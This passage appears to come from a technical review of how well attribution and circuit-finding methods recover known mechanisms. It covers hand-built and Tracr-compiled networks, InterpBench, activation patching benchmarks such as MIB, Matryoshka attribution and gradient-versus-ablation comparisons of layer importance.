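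Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check removal tests. They added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the counts through random connections, imitating how a trained network reacts to strange inputs. This disturbance lowered the correlation between a test's ranking of methods and the ranking by the known answer from 0.42 to 0.02 for an insertion test, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for a deletion test. The size of the drops depends on how strongly the added channels interfere, but they confirm that unfamiliar inputs can change which method appears best.

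*AttributionLab* does not cover Transformers. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, apply the same approach to a hand-designed vision Transformer as well as a convolutional network. They presented the work in August 2026. Testing several widely used methods, they found four problems:

- The explanations were not equally accurate for pixels that raise the output and pixels that lower it.
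- They highlighted every instance of a concept, even when only some instances affected the output.
- They misdescribed non-linear relationships between input and output.
- They did not show that an image belonged to a class because a feature was absent.

The problem with signs matches DeepSHAP's result in *AttributionLab*. Brandt and colleagues summarise their findings for both kinds of classifier together, so it is unclear whether the Transformer was harder to explain.

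### Two networks with the same answers

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four recurrent networks by hand to process sequences of symbols. Two of the networks solve the same task: they decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", allowing other letters in between. One network counts letters and completed pairs. The other rewrites its whole memory after each letter, imitating a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states.

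Hao removed the highest-scoring letter from a string, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no pair was left. The table gives the percentage of letters removed, averaged over 100 strings, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
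| Gradient×Input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Sum of the gradient's entries | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients (IG) came close to the best possible result on one network and did about as badly as chance on the other, although the two classify every string identically. The networks agree only on real strings, but IG also uses the points between a blank input and the string, where they can behave differently, so the result does not contradict implementation invariance. In another test, three versions of the counting network differed by less than 0.001 in how much each letter added to a counter, yet their IG heatmaps looked different.

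Hao added up the gradient's entries instead of taking its length, so the poor result for plain gradients does not extend to the gradient norm. In a simpler task, where the network decides whether a string has more a's than b's, the gradient's two entries cancel and every letter scores zero. The gradient norm would give every letter the same positive score, which fits a network that counts all letters equally.

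Whether some of the other results count as errors depends on the answer one expects. In "aacb", either "a" can form a pair with "b", so leave-one-out gives both "a"s a score of zero on the counting network, whereas Hao treats both as relevant.

### From a program to attention weights

Setting weights by hand is slow. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated it for Transformers with a compiler that translates readable code into weights. The code is in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to match what a Transformer can do. The compiler turns operations on each token separately into feed-forward blocks, and operations that select tokens and average their values into attention heads.

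One of their examples calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines:

| Code | Meaning | Part of the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | Mark each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0 | First feed-forward block |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Select the current position and all earlier ones | Queries and keys of a head in the second attention block |
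| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Average the marks at the selected positions | Values of the same head |

Tracr works out which values each variable can take, turns each operation into a block and assigns the blocks to layers. It reserves separate entries of the residual stream for each variable. Here the stream has 14 entries, 12 of which hold the input. The finished model has two layers, but its first attention block and last feed-forward block do nothing.

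For the input "x a c x", the feed-forward block produces the marks 1, 0, 0 and 1. The head gives every selected token an attention score of 100 and every other token 0, so the softmax divides the weight almost exactly evenly among the selected tokens.

| Position | Weight on first "x" | Weight on "a" | Weight on "c" | Weight on second "x" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "x" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
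| "a" | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| "c" | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Second "x" | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

A correct explanation of the last output must identify only the first feed-forward block and the head in the second attention block. It must also rank both "x" tokens above "a" and "c". The scores for "a" and "c" depend on the intervention. Replacing "a" with "b" leaves the output at ½, which suggests a score of zero, but deleting "a" raises the output to ⅔, which suggests a negative score. For the output at "c", the second "x" must score zero because the head does not select it.

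Lindner and colleagues propose compiled models as test cases for attribution methods but do not run such tests. For this small model, the scores can be calculated from the formulas. A heatmap of the attention weights at the last position gives all four tokens ¼, so it does not distinguish the "x" tokens from the others. Holding the attention weights constant gives ¼ to each "x" and zero to the others, which matches the effect of replacing a token with another letter.

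Gradient×Input gives far larger scores. The slope of the output with respect to a token's attention score is aⱼ(vⱼ − y), which is ¼ × ½ = ⅛ for each "x" and −⅛ for "a" and "c". Multiplying by the attention score of 100 gives 12.5 and −12.5. If we count a token's position vector as part of its embedding, each "x" scores 12.75 in total, and "a" and "c" score −12.5 each. These scores sum to the output, ½, so conservation holds, but each is about 25 times as large as the output in magnitude.

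#### When only the attention carries the answer

To count the "x" tokens instead of averaging their marks, Tracr uses a different mechanism. A head attends equally to every "x" and to a special token at the beginning, but copies a value of 1 only from the special token. If there are w selected tokens, the head's output is

y = 1/(1 + w)

and a feed-forward block then calculates w = 1/y − 1. For "x a c x", the head produces ⅓ and the block turns this into 2. This is the kind of construction that could let BERT recover a sum from an average, despite the theorem of Leemann and colleagues.

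A correct explanation must credit both "x" tokens, because replacing either one lowers the count to 1. But the "x" tokens affect the output only by drawing attention away from the special token. A method that holds the attention weights constant therefore gives them no credit, and all the credit that reaches the input goes to the special token. A heatmap of the attention weights does better here, because it highlights both "x" tokens and the special token but not "a" or "c". Which of the two methods is better therefore depends on the model's algorithm, which a developer usually does not know.

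#### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Tracr's models contain no LayerNorm, so a gradient method can do well on them without having to handle the operation that most damaged gradient explanations in the image classifiers Mehri and colleagues tested. Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, and its attention is all or nothing. Each variable also has its own subspace of the residual stream, whereas trained models seem to store many features in overlapping directions.

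Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream. The fraction program still worked when the stream was compressed from 14 entries to 6. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. It apparently stored each token's target position as a single number instead of a separate entry for each possible position. Training made the model more realistic, but the original program no longer described it exactly.

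### Training a Transformer around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, train small Transformers to have realistic weights while checking that each model keeps its known circuit, the set of parts that carries out the task. Of the 86 models in their collection, 85 have circuits that come from Tracr programs. The other uses a simplified version of a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with the right name.

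The fraction program is one of the 85. Its training works as follows:

1. **Assign the parts.** The researchers create a new Transformer with more heads than the task needs. They match each working part of the compiled model to a part in the same layer of the new one, and the remaining parts are spare.
2. **Train the circuit.** They run both models on one input, such as "x a c x", but replace the output of a matched part with its output for another input, such as "a a c x". If the part is the one that marks each "x", the compiled model's last answer changes from ½ to ¼. They adjust the new model's weights to give ¼ too.
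3. **Silence the spare parts.** They replace the output of a spare part in the same way and adjust the weights to keep the answer at ½.
4. **Train the task.** They run the new model without replacements and train it to answer ½.

They repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The 16 main models had to pass every replacement test on new data. Steps 2 and 4 come from an earlier method by Geiger and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues added step 3 because that method often left spare parts that affected the output. In the main models, replacing any one spare part changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and usually not at all.

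The resulting weights look much more like those of a Transformer trained normally on the same task. The models also behave more like normally trained ones when the researchers remove parts that a circuit-finding method has rejected. Across five tasks, their accuracy after such removals correlated at 0.80 with that of normal models, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's models.

The known circuits are not perfect ground truth, however. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of all parts outside the circuit with their averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They point out that changing many parts at once can create unnatural internal states. The parts outside the circuit may also compensate for one another, since training had replaced only one at a time. When training 69 models added later, they replaced a random selection of these parts together to discourage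 this.

### Which methods recovered the circuits?

Gupta and colleagues tested three families of methods on the 16 main models:

- ACDC works backward from the output. It removes each connection between parts if replacing what passes through it changes the output by less than a chosen threshold.
- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the model's parts or connections, with a penalty for keeping too many.
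- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing every connection at once. One version averages the gradients along a path, as IG does, using 10 points.

Each method's score measures how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the model's other connections. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The middle column gives the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model beats the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

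| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Subnetwork probing on parts | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients came close to ACDC. Any difference between them seems to be small, but a p-value of 0.10 from 16 models cannot establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the method is as good as ACDC. On a program that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

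The scoring may also disadvantage subnetwork probing when it is applied to parts, because a connection counts as found whenever the method keeps both ends, even if the circuit does not use that connection.

Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. Averaging gradients along a path helps in such cases, as it did for the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

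### Does failure here predict failure in large models?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method will not give faithful results in a large language model if it cannot find the circuit in a tiny model with one task. MIB, a later benchmark of circuit-finding methods, also includes one of their models.

Models built to a known design may lack the redundancy that causes trouble in larger models, and measurements from InterpBench support this objection. In the InterpBench model that completes sentences with names, replacing the output of a typical circuit part gave a wrong answer 99% of the time. In GPT-2 small, on the same task, the replacement gave a wrong answer 1.4% of the time for a typical part of the published circuit and 0.8% for a typical part outside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more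 redundant.

This objection limits what success can prove, but it does not weaken their claim about failure. If redundancy makes circuits harder to find, failing without it is even stronger evidence against a method. The models suit ACDC unusually well because ACDC tests one connection at a time, and InterpBench's training makes each circuit part matter when the researchers replace it alone. In GPT-2, where replacing one part rarely changes the answer, ACDC could discard two connections that back each other up.

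The claim about failure has a different weakness, because a method can fail on a built model for reasons peculiar to that model. Plain edge attribution patching may have failed because InterpBench's training produced unusually small gradients. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Nanda's similar gradient estimates were good for individual heads. The scores of 12.75 and −12.5 in the fraction program likewise result from Tracr multiplying attention scores by 100. Lindner and colleagues warn that some methods might rely on features that only real models have.

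An explanation failure found in a built model is likely to recur in trained models if they share its cause. They probably share the cause of the failure on the counting program, where holding the attention weights constant hid the tokens that mattered. Trained heads also use some tokens to set their attention weights and others to supply information, as in the question about "the author of the play".

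Models built to a known design are still hard to replace for testing explanations of internal parts, because models with the same behaviour can work differently inside. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to train 100 variants of each program, all with at least 96% accuracy. Leave-one-out scores for the numbers in a list would be similar for all 600 models, since the scores depend only on the models' answers. The correct set of attention heads would differ between models, and without the programs nobody could tell which set was correct for which model.

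Researchers could also use the same tools to add the missing redundancy. They could write a program in which two heads compute the same mark and either one is enough, then train a Transformer to keep both. A circuit-finding method would have to identify both heads, even though replacing either one alone would not change the output.

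## Do gradient scores find the heads and layers that matter?

The heads and layers of an ordinary Transformer are not designed by hand, so researchers can't look up which ones perform a task. But they can intervene on a model's parts more cleanly than on its input. Replacing one head's output leaves the sentence intact, whereas deleting a word breaks it. Researchers can then compare gradient scores with the measured effect of the replacement, although this reference also has faults.

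### Activation patching and its approximation

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero or to its average, which may be a value that the head never produces. Activation patching takes the value from a second prompt instead. To find the parts that make a model prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher would:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and store the output of every part.
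2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet", but replace one head's output with the stored one.
3. Record how far the difference between the logits for "are" and "is" falls.

If the difference falls from 2.5 to 1.0, the head has an effect of 1.5.

The second prompt determines what the test can detect. Both prompts here call for a verb, so a head that responds only to the need for a verb has the same output in both, and its measured effect is zero. Setting its output to zero might still ruin the prediction.

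Patching needs a separate run for every part. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, but about 32,000 connections between parts if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one gradient calculation. If a part's output is h on the first prompt and h′ on the second, then

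Estimated effect = (h − h′) · ∂f/∂h

with the gradient taken at the first prompt. As Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out, this is Gradient×Input under another name. The only change is that the baseline comes from a second prompt.

It therefore fails under saturation too. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − h), with h = 2 and h′ = 0, the estimate is zero although the true effect is 1. Integrated gradients helps by averaging the slope at m points between the two prompts' embeddings, x′ and x:

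Estimated effect = (h − h′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂h, with the k-th slope taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

If h changes in proportion to the embeddings, five steps give slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is 0.8. Both ends of the path are real prompts, which avoids the problem LayerNorm causes with a zero baseline.

Strictly, each slope should be multiplied by the change in h over its own step, not by the whole difference in h. Arora and colleagues tested both versions, and the two scored almost the same.

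### Four trained models and one known circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They used four tasks:

- completing sentences with the right name, as in one of the InterpBench models
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states
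- answering school science questions, in an easy and a hard set.

Not every model was used for every task. GPT-2 small, for instance, chose the right name 92% of the time but was right less than 10% of the time on the other tasks.

Each method ranks a model's components or connections. The test keeps the highest-ranked ones as a circuit and replaces everything else with values from a second prompt. If D is the difference between the logits of the two answers, then

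Faithfulness = (D with the circuit − D with everything replaced) / (D of the full model − D with everything replaced)

In the agreement example, D was 2.5 for "keys" and −2.1 for "key". A circuit that gives D = 1.58 has a faithfulness of (1.58 + 2.1)/(2.5 + 2.1) = 0.8.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary measures, each covering circuits from 0.1% to 100% of the model. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 improves CPR but worsens CMD, because it doesn't behave like the full model.

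They also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit for the name task, following InterpBench. For this model, the score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The table gives this score and the average CMD over the 11 combinations of trained model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
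|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients, path between embeddings | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| With integrated gradients, path between activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Exact patching, connections | 0.28 | – |

Integrated gradients clearly helped when methods scored whole components. For connections, plain attribution patching already worked well, and integrating gradients along the usual path between embeddings made little difference. The last variant moves each layer's activations along a separate path, which takes many more runs. It ranked the true connections best but did worse than plain attribution patching on Llama's science questions. With only one known circuit, a gap as small as 0.73 versus 0.71 doesn't show that one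 method is better.

Components score worse than connections partly because the benchmark counts keeping a component as keeping every connection that leaves it, including those the task does not need.

### Why ablation is not ground truth

Exact patching measures the effect that attribution patching estimates, but it doesn't always identify important connections better. This suggests that the effect is not the same as a connection's true importance. On the name task in GPT-2 small, exact patching was slightly better, with a CMD of 0.02 against 0.03 (lower is better). On the same task in Qwen, it scored 0.49, while attribution patching scored 0.16 and integrated gradients 0.03. On the known circuit, exact patching ranked the true connections worse than random scores did.

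Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. Second, it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The sign of the effects might also matter. If the ranking runs from the most positive effect to the most negative, a true connection that lowers the output ends up at the bottom.

But the score of 0.28 comes from a single model, and ACDC, which also replaces one connection at a time, did well on the 16 models of Gupta and colleagues. The low score may be due more to this set-up than to exact patching in general.

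Stronger evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who patched single components on 12 combinations of model and task. Ranking components by the exact effect of replacing each one gave an average CPR of 1.15. Integrated gradients with ten steps only approximates that effect, but it produced better circuits, with a CPR of 1.30. Patching in the other direction, by putting one component's normal output into a run on the second prompt, gave only 0.28, about the same as a random ranking.

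Both tests can miss parts that matter. Replacing one part of a normal run has no effect if another part supplies the same information, and restoring one part in an altered run has no effect if the model needs two parts together. A complete account would require testing every combination, and the 156 heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small have about 10⁴⁷ combinations.

The replacement value also matters. When Mueller and colleagues based attribution patching on average outputs instead of outputs from the second prompt, its CMD on GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.28. This comparison favours the second prompt because the test also uses that prompt's outputs. On the known circuit, the version based on averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73.

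A natural replacement that changes the answer is good evidence that the model used the part on that prompt. The result is much harder to interpret when the answer stays the same.

### Learning which parts to keep

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns scores for all the parts together. Every part starts with a score of zero. The program then repeats these steps:

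1. Pick a random number k of parts to keep.
2. Turn each score s into a weight α = 1/(1 + exp(−s − c)), choosing c so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each part's output set to α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its value on the second prompt.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

Because k changes at every step, one ranking has to work for both small and large circuits. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

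Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the method's expected scores are proportional to a form of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path, with the average score subtracted. The method differs from integrated gradients in its later steps, which take gradients in a model whose low-scoring parts have already been largely replaced, so interactions between parts can affect the scores.

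On MIB's tasks with whole components, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 2.06, compared with 0.46 for attribution patching and 1.32 for AttnLRP. With its learning switched off, it scored 1.33. The same tests show that integrated gradients scored too low in MIB because MIB used only five steps. Using ten steps raised its average from 0.82 to 1.30, and its score on the name task in Qwen from 0.25, which is no better than random, to 1.37. Using thirty steps brought no further gain.

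Arora and colleagues also added eight tasks for Llama-3.1 8B to the benchmark and extended it to smaller parts of the model, such as single neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The table gives CPR for two of these tasks, addition and choosing a verb after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet".

| Method | Agreement, components | Addition, components | Agreement, neurons | Addition, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
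| Random scores | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Attribution patching | 1.21 | 0.14 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.94 | 0.99 |
| AttnLRP | 1.23 | 1.19 | 2.07 | 1.19 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.51 | 1.89 | 7.66 | 5.52 |

Attribution patching works about as well as integrated gradients for agreement but is no better than chance at finding the components that perform addition. Testing it only on agreement would not reveal this failure. On MIB's original tasks, the weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on feed-forward blocks, not attention heads. Nanda's estimates for GPT-2 small had a similar weakness.

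A circuit can have a very high CPR and still fail to reproduce the full model's behaviour. In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led MIB's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6 for connections, against 1.95 for the runner-up. An average faithfulness of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. The training rewards this, so it keeps the parts that push towards the answer and drops those that push against it. These circuits show which parts support an answer, but their CMD must be at least about 4.6, far worse than the 0.72 of a random ranking.

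Arora and colleagues recognise that CPR has flaws and add a measure called compactness, which is based on how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. For connections, integrated gradients averaged 0.93 on compactness and the standard version of Matryoshka attribution averaged 0.83. Integrated gradients also led for neurons, by 0.69 to 0.62 on agreement and by 0.51 to 0.46 on addition. Choosing small values of k more often during training closed most of these gaps. Matryoshka attribution's large lead on CPR therefore does not mean it is the best method for finding a small set of parts sufficient for the task.

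### Gradients of the weights

Some researchers rank components by the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, often to decide which parts to delete from a model to make it smaller. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared this ranking with ablation in four-layer Transformers. Each model had 16 heads and four feed-forward blocks. Ye trained the models to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. The gradient score of a component with N weights W is

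G = average of ‖∇_W L‖ / √N

where L is the loss on a batch of test lists. For heads, Ye used only the value and output matrices and left out queries and keys. The reference was the loss of accuracy when a component's average output replaced its actual output.

| Task | Training runs | Mean rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

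Replacing outputs with zero instead of the average gave similar means, 0.73 and 0.34. On sorting, the gradient ranked many heads in the second layer much higher than ablation did, and many in the last layer much lower. The gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last.

Redundancy explains part of the mismatch. In the sorting models, removing a single over-ranked component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, removing them one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, while removing them together lowered it from 73% to zero.

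Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average loss from removing one head. The individual results would predict the sum of those losses. The ten models had 35 over-ranked heads in total, or three to four each. If the joint test removed about that many from each model, the expected loss would be roughly 11 points and the actual loss about four times as large, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

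Removing components in pairs also casts doubt on the label "over-ranked". When Ye removed the two most over-ranked components from the sorting models, performance fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most under-ranked. The high gradient scores of the over-ranked components may therefore have been correct, with single ablations missing their importance. On the reversal task, however, removing the under-ranked pair lowered performance more, by 36.4 points against 10.1.

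The study provides little evidence about attribution patching or Gradient×Input, because a weight-gradient norm measures something different. It shows how much the loss would respond to changing a component, even if the component currently contributes almost nothing. Suppose a component multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 0.01, and the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to the result. The gradient for the weight is 3 × 2 = 6, but the component's output is only 0.03, so Gradient×Input gives it a score of 0.03 × 2 = 0.06.

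### Why a slope and a removal disagree

In September 2026, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, analysed the same mismatch for whole layers. State-space models, such as Mamba, pass information between tokens through a running internal state instead of attention. For a layer with weights θ, loss gradient g and second derivatives H, the paper approximates the effect of removal as

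Rise in loss ≈ −g · θ + ½ θᵀHθ

The gradient norm uses only the length of g, so it ignores the size and direction of the weights and the curvature, which is the second term. For example, if training minimizes the loss (θ − 3)², it ends at θ = 3, where the gradient is zero. Setting θ to zero would still raise the loss by 9, all from the curvature term. Training pushes average gradients towards zero, so a layer that the model depends on heavily can have a small gradient.

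Across the pretrained Transformers, the two rankings agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.47 between gradient norms and the rise in loss from skipping a layer. Ablation and fine-tuning disagreed more. In eight Transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers that fine-tuning changed most tended to matter least when skipped, with an average correlation of −0.39. In four Mamba models, the correlation was 0.24. These results are useful for deciding which layers to fine-tune, but the size of a fine-tuning update does not explain an existing prediction.

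Abbes and colleagues attribute the difference to depth. A change in an early layer passes through every later block, and those blocks can enlarge it. In the Transformers, the first layer accounted for 62% of the total rise in loss from skipping layers one at a time, compared with 19% in Mamba. They argue that no Mamba layer has this special role because each one reads the current token directly. This part of the argument is weak because Mamba's layers read a residual stream, just as a Transformer's blocks do.

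The evidence on gradients in state-space models is also limited. The researchers computed plain gradient scores for only one of the four Mamba models. They measured squared gradient norms in two larger ones, which were positively related to the effect of skipping a layer.

Ye's finding that gradients overestimate the importance of early heads may not extend to these pretrained Transformers. In these models, the first layer accounts for most of the importance measured by ablation, and gradient norms tend to match the ablation results.
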